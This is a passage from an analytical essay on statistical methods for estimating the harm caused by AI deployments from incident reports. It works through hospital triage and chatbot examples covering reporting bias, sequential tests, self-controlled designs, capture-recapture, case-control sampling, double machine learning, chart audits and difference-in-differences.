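Suppose a group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. If the group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β, its relative risk must be at least β / b. In Dai and colleagues' example, no group's ratio is more than 25% above average (b = 1.25), and one group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. Its members must then suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person.

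The proof is short and correct, but b can't be determined from the reports, so an analyst has to estimate it from other evidence or defend a guess. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be consistent with a group that suffers no more harm than average.

In the hospital example, severe cases make up 70% of the visits with the triage tool. If people report 10% of the missed diagnoses in these visits, whatever the severity, 168 of the 186 reports (90%) concern severe patients, who are therefore over-represented by a factor of 1.29. The method recovers the exact ratio of severe patients' risk of a missed diagnosis with the tool (2.4%) to the average risk (1.86%).

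However, the tool didn't cause this disparity. Without it, the same severe patients would have had a 2% risk against an average of 1.55%, which is also a ratio of 1.29. The test correctly shows that severe patients fare worse than others, but it can't show how they would have fared without the tool.

Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for a group's absolute risk. It requires two more quantities: the probability that a harmed member of the group files a report and the probability that an unharmed member does, each divided by the average reporting rate for everyone. If these are T and F, and T is larger, then:

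risk in the group ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

With β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, at least half the group must have suffered harm. For the hospital's severe patients, F is 0 and T is about 54 (10% divided by 0.186%), so the formula gives 1.29 / 54 = 2.4%, which is correct. An analyst could calculate this only if they already knew that people report 10% of misses, and incident records usually lack that number.

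#### Testing as the reports arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and anyone who checks the totals after each one will probably see a striking imbalance by chance eventually. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the probability of ever flagging a group wrongly, however long the test runs.

One of their tests works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test is whether the group files more than 20% of the reports. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplying it by 1.4 for each report from the group and by 0.9 for each report from anyone else. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the bets break even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The stake is therefore unlikely to become very large unless the group files more than 20%.

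With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its stake reaches 29 / 0.1 = 290. The real algorithm also adjusts its bet sizes as it runs.

The other tests count each group's reports and flag a group when the count exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. One version uses a wide margin that is valid for any number of reports. Another uses a narrower margin that is approximately valid only in large samples.

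#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With β = 2, every test flagged young men first.

| Test | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Boys aged 12–17 flagged after |
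|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Counting, wide margin | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Counting, narrow margin | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |

The tests flagged boys later, partly because regulators didn't authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test only slightly, to 80 reports for young men and 302 for boys. Later research confirmed that young men were the worst affected, so the tests might have identified the right group earlier and with less data.

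Dai and colleagues relied partly on hindsight because they knew to look for myocarditis, although they point out that case studies in early 2021 could have prompted the same search. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine, by assuming that the split between men and women was the same at every age. A group that gets myocarditis more often for other reasons would be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless.

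The second experiment combined real mortgage decisions from 2019 at three of the largest US lenders with simulated reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The experiment covered 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, and simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain. In the second, everyone who was refused complained, and in the third, those with weaker finances were more likely to complain. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports. The "true risk" is the relative risk of the first group the test flagged, calculated from the full lending data.

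| Who complained most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Weaker finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a substantially higher risk even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm in question, which is better than the proof guarantees. Dai and colleagues wanted to detect relative risks of at least 1.2, so setting β to 1.8 allows for a b of 1.5. In the second and third patterns, the most extreme group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, well above 1.5.

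The cost of caution was high, though. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26, and in the first pattern one of the 100 runs raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The narrow-margin counting test was much faster but less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. (That figure may be a misprint, since the same test gave 1.47 and 1.58 at the thresholds on either side.)

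The measure of harm is also an imperfect measure of discrimination. If one group has more applicants with healthy finances, more of its members will be refused despite healthy finances, even if the lender treats everyone alike.

These tests would not work on today's AI incident databases. Dai and colleagues exclude "accident catalogs" of one-off, large-scale events, and cite the AIID as an example. Their method needs individual complaints about one named system and a known population of users. A lender or a hospital could supply both. Even then, the result would show which users fare worst, and the regulator would need another method to find out how much harm the system causes.

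### Using each person as their own comparison

To tell whether a vaccine causes myocarditis, researchers need to know how often vaccinated people would have developed it without the vaccine. Self-controlled designs estimate this from other periods in the same people's lives. They need data only on people who suffered the harm, so they seem ideal for incident records.

The best-known version is the self-controlled case series, which Farrington introduced in 1995, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. It became widely known through research on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In *Core Concepts*, Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related study of COVID-19 vaccines that used five European databases. It compared the rate of myocarditis in the 28 days after each dose with the rate in the same people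 between 90 and 30 days before their first dose. The researchers left out the last 29 days before vaccination because people who had just had myocarditis might have postponed the injection.

Suppose a hospital and a chatbot provider combined their records on 120 people whom the hospital had treated for self-harm in the same year. All of them started using the chatbot during that year, and 18 harmed themselves in their first four weeks of use. The other 102 did so in the remaining 48 weeks:

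rate ratio = (18 / 4) / (102 / 48) = 2.1

Each person contributes to both periods, so a past suicide attempt or a difficult childhood can't explain the difference between the periods, even if the provider doesn't know about it. This is a major advantage over double machine learning, which can adjust only for measured variables.

But the design does not control for circumstances that change over the year. A break-up, for example, could lead a person both to start confiding in a chatbot and to self-harm. In the hospital example, self-controlled designs would help little even for patients who visited twice, once with the triage tool and once without, because severity varies between visits and staff would tend to use the tool on the more serious one.

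Selective recording can also create a false effect. Bots and colleagues warn that if people are more likely to record harms soon after a vaccination, the estimate will be too high. If self-harm in the first four weeks of chatbot use were twice as likely to be recorded as later self-harm, equal recording would have left 9 early cases instead of 18. The rate ratio would then be 1.06, which is almost no effect.

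The effect must also be temporary. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people in high-profile suicide cases often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. If the danger builds up over months, much of the extra harm will fall in the 48 weeks meant to represent normal life, and the method will underestimate it.

Deaths are also a problem, because the standard case series assumes that the harm doesn't cut observation short. Researchers can instead use a case-crossover design, which looks backwards from the event. For example, one study in Hong Kong compared heart attack patients' use of the antibiotic clarithromycin in the 14 days before the attack with their use in 100 other 14-day periods.

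A backward-looking comparison assumes that exposure has no strong trend over time, but chatbot use has grown greatly. Someone who died in December 2025 was more likely to have used a chatbot that week than a year earlier, even if chatbots had nothing to do with the death. Researchers can correct for the trend by measuring how use changed among similar people who suffered no harm, but that requires data beyond the reports of harm.

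All these designs depend on accurate dates for both the harm and the exposure. Bots and colleagues explain that a study of effects within minutes needs event times accurate to the minute. An AIID entry may even give the wrong year, as the one about the Nevada sepsis alert does. More careful editing could fix the date, but the entry would still lack a record of when the person did and didn't interact with the system. Providers may have that record in their logs, but someone would have to link it to medical or other records of harm.

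### Estimating what nobody recorded

Capture-recapture methods estimate how many cases are missing from every list. Ecologists developed them to count animals, and epidemiologists now use them for groups that are hard to survey, such as people with drug problems. With two lists, the simplest estimate is:

total cases = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both

Suppose the hospital's complaints office knows of 186 of the 1,860 missed diagnoses with the triage tool, and local reporters have independently found 93. About 9 should appear on both lists. The reporters have therefore found about one in twenty of the misses the office knows about, which suggests they have found about one in twenty of all misses. This gives an estimated total of about 20 × 93, or 1,860, which matches the true total.

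Now suppose the reporters get most of their stories from people who have already complained to the hospital, so that 62 cases are on both lists. The estimate becomes 186 × 93 / 62 = 279, less than a sixth of the true number. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. When it does, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The same happens if some cases are more newsworthy than others, because both lists will contain the dramatic ones and miss the rest.

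AI incident databases violate this assumption. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 1,200 incidents from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, all reported in the news media. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. Some databases also copy from others. Kumar and colleagues say their registry of AI agent failures relies on the AIID's English summaries for some events outside the English-speaking world.

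A third list can help statisticians estimate how strongly the other lists depend on each other. But they still have to assume that there is no dependence involving all the lists at once. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?* that this assumption will often fail when one source passes cases directly to another, and that the estimates may then be seriously biased. They call the cases passed on in this way "precaptured".

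*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from many countries. The researchers planned to use capture-recapture to estimate how many accidents were missing, by comparing the corpus with two global compilations. They abandoned the estimate because the corpus already included records from both compilations, so the overlap would have reflected what their software had copied. They concluded that no statistical model of the dependence between the sources could fix this.

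Incident lists compiled from separate sources would be more useful. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and an open submission process to its monitor. If it keeps these sources distinguishable, analysts could compare them with the news reports. Lawsuits and news coverage often prompt each other, however, so the two would not be fully independent. Insurance claims or hospital complaints might be more independent.

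Capture-recapture could even help correct for uneven reporting if the lists were good enough. If the hospital estimated the true totals as 1,860 misses with the tool and 950 without it, the reporting rates would be 10% (186 reports) and 4% (38 reports), which gives the correct reporting ratio of 2.5. But this would require at least two independent lists that include ordinary missed diagnoses, and AI incident databases exclude such misses.

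## Does adding data on people who were not harmed solve the problem?

Incident records leave out people who were not harmed and people who were harmed without AI, but a hospital or health authority could often supply data on both. Researchers can use two kinds of method with such data. One compares harmed people with a sample of others, and the other extends double machine learning (DML) to cases in which some people's outcomes are unknown. Both work in the hospital example if the analyst has a fair sample of the missed diagnoses, but not if the analyst has only the reported ones.

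### Sampling by outcome

A random sample contains few examples of a rare harm. Among 2,000 randomly chosen severe hospital visits, we would expect about 46 missed diagnoses. Researchers therefore often start with the harmed people and then add a comparison group.

Jun and Lee (2021) analyse two designs that include people who were not harmed in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*. In a case-control study, researchers draw one random sample from people who suffered the harm and another from people who did not. In a case-population study, the second sample comes from the whole population, including the harmed, and is often an existing census or survey.

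Both designs reverse the usual question. The analyst takes patients with a missed diagnosis and asks how many of them staff had triaged with the tool. The number of misses in each group is the number of visits multiplied by the risk, so:

misses with tool / misses without tool = (visits with tool / visits without tool) × relative risk

Dividing the left side by the ratio of visits gives the relative risk. Statisticians call the result an odds ratio. In a case-population study, it equals the relative risk apart from sampling error, because the second sample shows how often staff use the tool on all patients. In a case-control study, the second sample shows how often they used it on patients whose visit went well, which is nearly the same as how often they used it on all patients if harm is rare.

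The relative risk is causal only if the analyst has adjusted for every confounder. In the hospital, looking at severe visits alone is enough:

| Data on severe visits | Misses, with / without tool | Comparison group, with / without tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses, all visits (case-population) | 1,680 / 600 | 70,000 / 30,000 | 1.2 |
| All misses, correct diagnoses (case-control) | 1,680 / 600 | 68,320 / 29,400 | 1.205 |
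| Reported misses, all visits | 168 / 24 | 70,000 / 30,000 | 3.0 |
| AI incident database, all visits | 168 / 0 | 70,000 / 30,000 | no finite value |

The first design can save a lot of work. Suppose the hospital had found all 2,280 severe misses but checked tool use in only 2,000 randomly chosen severe visits instead of all 100,000. The 95% confidence interval would widen only from about 1.09–1.32 to 1.05–1.37.

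The case-control design does almost as well here because missed diagnoses are rare. If the tool had doubled a risk of 20% to 40%, the odds ratio would have been 2.67 instead of 2. Jun and Lee warn that the error can be sizeable even for a rare harm. In their example, the harm affects 1% of people, and the treatment reached 70% of those harmed but only 10% of the others. The odds ratio is then 21 and the relative risk 19.7. (They add that a treatment with no effect would show an odds ratio of about 2.4 in this situation, but this is a slip. It would show exactly 1.)

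Earlier researchers called the harmed people in a case-population comparison group "contamination". Jun and Lee point out that, ironically, this contamination makes the causal effect easier to identify.

Both designs assume that the cases are a random sample of everyone who suffered the harm. In the third row of the table, the hospital's uneven reporting breaks that assumption and again inflates the result from 1.2 to 3.0. Even a perfect comparison group can't correct this error, because the error comes from which cases were reported.

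An AI incident database contains no misses that occurred without the tool, so the hospital can't use it to compare the tool with ordinary triage, even if it adds visit counts. If people were equally likely to report harms from two versions of the tool, the hospital could compare the versions by dividing each one's incidents by its visits.

Machine learning can adjust for many covariates in these designs. *Average Adjusted Association* (Jun and Lee, 2022) develops two DML estimators of the average log odds ratio. One predicts the outcome from the treatment and covariates, while the other predicts the treatment from the outcome and covariates. The second is the natural choice when researchers sampled people by outcome.

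Jun and Lee tested both DML estimators on census survey data about 17,816 white male graduates in California, asking whether men with a higher degree were more likely to have a very high income. After adjustment for age and industry, the estimators gave odds ratios of 2.06 and 2.04. An ordinary logistic regression with the same 274 predictors gave about 1.5 or 2.4, depending on the direction of prediction. Jun and Lee recommend reporting both DML estimates as a check. But both estimators would use the same cases, so they could agree perfectly on a relative risk of 3.0 in the hospital's reports.

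### Bounds when a confounder is missing

If the hospital had never recorded severity, neither design would give the causal relative risk. Jun and Lee show that the odds ratio still gives an upper bound on it under two assumptions. The first, monotone treatment response, is that the deployment doesn't prevent the harm in anyone. The second, monotone treatment selection, is that the people exposed to the deployment would have been at least as likely to suffer the harm as the unexposed people if both groups had been exposed, and also if neither had. The causal relative risk then lies between 1 and the odds ratio, and these assumptions and the data don't narrow the range further.

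For all visits to the hospital, the case-population odds ratio is (1,860 / 950) / (100,000 / 100,000) = 1.96. The range is therefore 1 to 1.96, which contains the true value of 1.2. The second assumption holds because staff used the tool mostly on sicker patients. If they had used it mostly on mild cases, as in the earlier variation, the odds ratio would have been about 0.74. This upper limit would have been below the lower limit of 1, which would have shown that at least one assumption was false.

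The lower limit of 1 comes entirely from the first assumption, so a regulator can't use it as evidence that a tool causes harm. The assumption would be false if the tool had caused 400 misses and prevented 90. It is even less plausible for a chatbot, which might encourage one user to self-harm and talk another out of it. In a case-population study, the upper limit needs only the second assumption, so researchers could drop the first and still learn how large the average effect could be.

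The method's value depends on how low the upper limit is. Jun and Lee compared 223 surveyed members of drug-trafficking gangs in Rio de Janeiro's favelas with 17,175 men and boys aged 10 to 25 in the census. About 90% of the gang members were not in school, compared with 46% of the census group. After adjustment for race, age, illiteracy, house ownership and religion, the odds ratio was 15, with a 95% confidence limit of 24.

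Being out of school could therefore have anywhere from no effect on the chance of joining a gang to a fifteenfold increase. Some of the association may exist because boys drop out after joining, or because a lack of family support leads to both. Jun and Lee describe the results as "suggestive of potentially large impacts" of keeping young men in school, which seems too strong because the range includes no impact.

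The increase in percentage points is even less certain, because it depends on how common gang membership is. The upper limit would be 33 points if 5% of the population were in gangs and 99 points if 15% were. A regulator would have the same difficulty calculating a tool's added risk per patient from a case sample without knowing how common the harm was.

Their other example is more informative. Among students at two universities in Pakistan, having attended a private school multiplied the chance of being at the more selective one by at most 1.21, and the confidence limits stayed below 2. A low upper limit like this could help clear an AI system of suspicion, but it could also clear a harmful one if companies or staff concealed its failures. If people reported misses with the hospital's tool only half as often as other misses, the upper limit would fall from 1.96 to 0.98, below the true relative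 risk of 1.2.

### Double machine learning with missing outcomes

The second method starts with a list of everyone, including people whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose the hospital phones patients a month after their visit to check whether their diagnosis was right, and reaches 80% of severe patients but only 20% of mild ones. If the analyst ignored the patients it didn't reach, severe patients would count too heavily in the average, and the doubly robust version of DML would give an average effect of 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.25.

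Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, correct this by adding a third prediction. For each treatment d (1 for the tool, 0 for no tool), the analyst calculates the following for every visit and takes the average:

μ(d,X) + 1[D = d] × S × (Y − μ(d,X)) / (p(d,X) × π(d,X))

S is 1 if the hospital knows the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and 1[D = d] is 1 for visits with treatment d and 0 for the rest. The algorithm predicts the average outcome among patients whose outcome is known, μ(d,X), and the probability of receiving the treatment, p(d,X). The new term is π(d,X), the probability that the hospital learns the outcome. The estimated effect is the average for d = 1 minus the average for d = 0.

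The formula counts each mild patient the hospital reached as five, because the hospital reached only one in five of them. This brings the estimate back to 0.25 points. As with ordinary DML, the estimate is correct if either the outcome predictions or both sets of probabilities are correct.

Bia and colleagues applied the method to Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They could observe hourly wages only for participants who had a job, and they found some evidence that training raised women's wages in the longer run.

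A practical weakness is that the formula divides by two probabilities, either of which may be small. If the hospital learned only 4% of outcomes, a mild patient triaged with the tool would have a weight of 1 / (0.3 × 0.04), or about 83. In *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that such small probabilities can make conventional DML highly sensitive to its settings. Their alternative, which learns the weights directly, gave more stable results.

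More fundamentally, Bia and colleagues require that selection "neither be affected by nor affect" the outcome. The phone survey meets this condition if patients with a missed diagnosis are as likely to answer as other patients with the same severity and triage. That is doubtful, since some patients with a missed diagnosis will have died.

Incident reports break the condition because harm triggers a report. If the analyst defines S as 1 for reported visits, every known outcome is a missed diagnosis. The algorithm then estimates μ(d,X) as 1 for everyone, the correction is zero, and both averages equal 1, so the estimated effect is zero however harmful the tool is. If the analyst instead treats every unreported visit as harmless, no outcomes are missing and the method becomes ordinary DML, which gave 0.10 points.

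Bia and colleagues mention a different assumption in a footnote, under which selection may depend on the outcome but not on the treatment once the outcome and covariates are known. For missed diagnoses, this would mean a reporting ratio of 1 within each level of severity. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital system that records all errors in the same way, but it is hard to defend for news coverage of AI.

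### What could change reporting without changing harm?

Outcomes can also be missing for reasons nobody recorded. For example, patients who still feel ill may be more willing to answer the phone. Bia and colleagues handle this with an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of observing an outcome but doesn't affect the outcome and is unrelated to its hidden causes.

The hospital could choose at random how many times to phone each patient. An algorithm would then estimate the probability that the hospital learns each patient's outcome, based on the number of calls, whether the tool was used, and the covariates. The analyst would add that probability to the covariates and compare patients with and without the tool whose outcomes the hospital was equally likely to learn. If the model is right, these patients are also comparable in their hidden willingness to answer.

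Such an instrument generally has to vary continuously and strongly influence selection. Even then, the method estimates the effect only for people whose outcomes are known. Extending that estimate to everyone also requires assuming that, among people equally willing to answer, the average effect is the same whether or not the hospital reached them.

*Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (Dolgikh and Potanin, 2026; first released in 2025) allows for several stages of selection. For example, researchers can calculate the share of income that a household spends on food only if the household discloses both its income and its food spending. An interviewer's age or sex might serve as an instrument, because it may influence whether people answer but not how much they spend on food.

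The stages of selection in Dolgikh and Potanin seem similar to the filters between a harm and an incident database, but they assume that the analyst knows which stages each person passed. Nobody could know at which stage an undetected missed diagnosis dropped out. Both methods also need some known outcomes without harm. If every known outcome is a missed diagnosis, the estimate remains exactly zero with any instrument.

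Suitable instruments for incident reporting are hard to find. A campaign that encourages staff to report errors might also make them more careful. The closure of a local newspaper would reduce reporting, but it could also weaken scrutiny of the hospital. New disclosure laws give companies a reason to fix their products. A randomly assigned follow-up call is a better candidate because it comes after the visit and can't change whether the diagnosis was right.

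A "shadow variable", by contrast, predicts the outcome but has no further influence on whether anyone records it once the outcome is known. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) explains how this can help when the outcome determines what is missing, as in incident reports. A blood test on arrival might qualify if an abnormal result made a missed diagnosis more likely but didn't make a miss more newsworthy.

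However, according to the paper, a shadow variable makes identification possible but doesn't guarantee it, and reports of harm alone don't provide enough information. If reported misses were three times as common after an abnormal result, actual misses would be too, whether people reported 4% of them or 40%.

### Linking outcomes to usage logs

A hospital wouldn't need to model reporting if it counted missed diagnoses the same way for every patient. It could search admission records, insurance claims and death registers for anyone who returned seriously ill soon after being sent home. If it then linked those outcomes to a log of tool use and to each patient's severity, it could fill in every column of the table for the hospital example except the counterfactual one.

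The usage log is often missing. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out that medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of an AI system. They propose MedLog, a standard for creating a record every time a model runs, with the model version, user, patient, inputs and outputs. The hospital can later add what happened to the patient.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places. One was an intensive care unit in Bern, where it made 223,840 records of BEACON, a system that warns of organ failure, during 212 admissions. In patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's risk score averaged 0.18 when their last blood test was under two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The system had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried. An incident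 database would be unlikely to show this, because people rarely report that a system failed to warn them.

The logs were less informative about what BEACON caused. Clinicians ordered a particular blood test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's decline could have triggered both the alarm and the test.

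The trial in which MedLog was embedded will provide a better comparison. It randomly assigns periods with and without BEACON's alerts to two parts of the unit, and compares deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. The 212 logged admissions all come from the group with alerts, so making this comparison would require outcome data on other patients even if the log recorded AI use perfectly.

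In New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment, covering 791,319 people. Linking predictions to outcomes at that scale was feasible because clinics already record who turns up. A missed diagnosis is harder to link because it may come to light months later in a different hospital. Noori and colleagues suggest grading the strength of each link between an AI output and an outcome, so that analysts don't treat a guess as an established connection.

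They also warn that hospitals may try to save storage by logging only high-risk cases. That would bring back selective recording in a system meant to avoid it. MedLog also can't record the use of a consumer chatbot on someone's own phone.

Few organisations are close to this standard. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) still describes monitoring real health outcomes as a long-term ideal, limited because separate organisations hold the data. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues found no validated methods for doing so.

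### Auditing what nobody reported

A cheaper option is to keep the existing reports and investigate a random sample of unreported cases. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) sets out the theory, which grew out of research on the long-term results of weight-loss surgery. Following up some of the patients with missing outcomes can identify a causal effect even when the outcome affected whether it was recorded. The follow-up sample must be random within known groups, and the researchers must find out what happened to the people in it.

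The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done a similar audit of hospital care in general. For its report *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, reviewers read the medical records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and identified those who had been harmed. Investigators then checked whether the hospitals' own surveillance had picked up the same events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that the surveillance had missed half of them, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm.

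Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones. They more often missed harms from surgery and other procedures, and teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals did. If teaching hospitals were also the first to adopt an AI tool, their weaker surveillance could make the tool look safer than it was.

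Hospitals seldom reported even captured harms to outside authorities. Official rules required them to report 15 of 94 captured events, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

The triage hospital could run the same kind of audit separately for patients with and without the tool. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 random charts from each group of severe patients without a reported miss. They should find about 108 misses among the tool's patients and 96 among the others. Scaling these up to all unreported visits and adding the reported misses gives:

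| Severe visits | Reported misses | Estimated unreported misses | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tool (70,000) | 168 | 1,512 | 2.4% |
| Without tool (30,000) | 24 | 576 | 2.0% |

The relative risk is 1.2 again, and the hospital also learns that people report 10% of misses with the tool and 4% of misses without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.55. This excludes the 3.0 from the raw reports but includes 1, so it doesn't show that the tool does any harm. To narrow the interval enough to exclude 1, reviewers would need to read about 20,000 charts in total.

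The hospital could review fewer charts overall by sampling a larger share of those from patients who came back within a few days, and giving each of those charts less weight in the calculation. The reviewers shouldn't know which patients staff had triaged with the tool, because their opinion of AI might influence what they count as a missed diagnosis. They would also have to trace patients who went to another hospital or died at home, since those patients' charts may look like successful visits.

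## Can the timing of a rollout reveal the harm a deployment caused?

An audit of charts corrects for uneven reporting, but the comparison between patients with and without the tool still depends on measuring severity and every other confounder. An analyst can instead use the way an organisation introduced the system. If some hospitals get a triage tool a year before others, the analyst can compare how results changed in the early and late hospitals, rather than comparing patients who may differ in ways nobody recorded. Economists often use such arbitrary differences in timing, geography or administrative rules in place of an experiment.

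### Before and after, with a comparison group

In another version of the hospital example, a group of hospitals with 70,000 severe and 30,000 mild visits a year introduces the tool for every patient on 1 January. A second group, with 30,000 severe and 70,000 mild visits a year, continues without it. The risks are the same as in the first version, and people report 10% of missed diagnoses that involve the tool and 4% of those that don't.

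| | Year before | Year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses, adopting hospitals | 1,550 | 1,860 | 1.2 |
| All misses, comparison hospitals | 950 | 950 | 1.0 |
| Reported misses, adopting hospitals | 62 | 186 | 3.0 |
| Reported misses, comparison hospitals | 38 | 38 | 1.0 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison hospitals from the change in the adopting ones. With complete records, that gives (1,860 − 1,550) − (950 − 950) = 310, the true number of additional misses. The adopting hospitals treat much sicker patients, but the analyst doesn't need to know how sick anyone was. Their patients were just as sick the year before, so the difference in severity cancels out.

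Applied to reports, the same subtraction gives 124 additional misses and a ratio of 3.0 instead of 1.2. The design removes all of the confounding but doesn't reduce the reporting bias, because reporting changed in the same hospitals at the same time as the risk.

Analysts normally check this design by looking at whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. Here the check would be falsely reassuring. Reports would have held steady at 62 and 38 a year until the tool arrived, then jumped only in the adopting hospitals, which is the same pattern a dangerous tool would produce.

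Difference-in-differences does correct for changes in reporting that affect everyone equally. If a national scandal had raised the reporting rate from 4% to 10% in both groups, reports would have risen from 62 to 186 in the adopting hospitals and from 38 to 95 in the others. Dividing the first increase by the second (3.0 / 2.5) gives the correct ratio of 1.2.

The key assumption, known as parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. "The same amount" can mean the same number of misses or the same percentage. Suppose a bad flu season makes every kind of miss 10% more likely in the second year, so that the adopting hospitals have 2,046 misses and the others 1,045. Subtraction now gives 401 additional misses, although the tool caused only 341. Dividing the proportional changes (1.32 / 1.10) still gives the correct ratio, 1.2. An analyst has to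 decide in advance which kind of change both groups would have shared, and the choice matters most when the groups start from very different levels.

The parallel trends assumption would also fail if only the adopting hospitals cut their night staff in January, or if they had bought the tool after an unusually bad year. In the second case, misses would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimate would include that drop as an effect of the tool.

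### Rollouts in several stages

A company often introduces a system in one place after another, which gives an analyst several comparisons. The standard regression can give badly wrong estimates if the effect grows over time. Suppose two hospitals each miss 100 diagnoses a year without a tool, and the tool adds 20 missed diagnoses in its first year and 40 in its second, as staff come to rely on it.

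| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that adopts in year 2 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Hospital that adopts in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter gains 20 misses and the late adopter none, so the comparison correctly gives 20. Between years 2 and 3, both gain 20, so the tool appears to have no effect on the late adopter. The regression averages the two comparisons and estimates 10 additional misses a year. The true average over the three hospital-years with the tool is about 27.

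The mistake is to use a hospital that already has the tool to estimate what happens without it. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, avoids this by making a separate comparison for each starting date, using only places that AI demand has not yet reached. In the example, that would leave only the comparison between years 1 and 2, which gives the right answer for the tool's first year. To estimate the effect in the second year, an analyst would need a hospital that never adopted the tool.

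Companies already run rollouts that suit this design. The firm in *When Less Is More* (2026) lowered its target for employees' use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, at different times in different branches. Branches that switched resembled the others at the start (a joint test for differences gave p = 0.49). This is encouraging, but difference-in-differences needs similar trends, and two branches can start at the same level while one is rising and the other falling.

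Timing is less reliable evidence when individuals choose when to start using a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares software developers' output before and after they start using AI tools, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Even with that subtraction, the comparison would overstate the tools' effect on output if developers tended to start using them at the beginning of a busy project.

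### When only one place adopts

Sometimes only one city adopts a system, and no other city is similar enough to serve as a comparison on its own. The Seattle Fire Department, which ran an AI system on its emergency medical calls from December 2023, is an example. Synthetic control builds a comparison from several other cities. An algorithm searches for a weighted average of their ambulance response times, perhaps 60% of one city's and 40% of another's, that closely followed Seattle's for years before the AI system arrived. The estimated effect is the difference between Seattle's response times and that average afterwards.

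The method assumes that, without the software, Seattle would have kept tracking this average, which is easier to believe after five years of close agreement than after five months. It fails if something else changed in Seattle at the same time, or if one of the comparison cities bought similar software. Because only one city is treated as the adopter, analysts usually repeat the calculation for each comparison city as if it had adopted the software instead. If several show a gap as large as Seattle's, then Seattle's gap could easily be due to chance.

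### Instruments and cut-offs

In the previous section's follow-up survey, an instrument changed whose outcomes the hospital knew. An instrument can also change who is exposed to a deployment. Such an instrument must influence whether staff use the system, share no causes with the harm, and affect the harm only through that use.

Suppose the triage tool works smoothly with one brand of patient-record software and awkwardly with another. Staff use the tool on 70% of visits in hospitals with the first brand and 20% in hospitals with the second, and they miss 1.425% and 1.3% of diagnoses. Dividing the difference in misses by the difference in use gives the effect:

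(1.425 − 1.3) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.25 percentage points

That matches the average effect in the hospital example, again without using any record of severity. This assumes that staff divide their use of the tool equally between severe and mild patients. In general, the method estimates the effect only for visits where the software determined whether staff used the tool. If those were all severe visits, the estimate would be 0.4 points.

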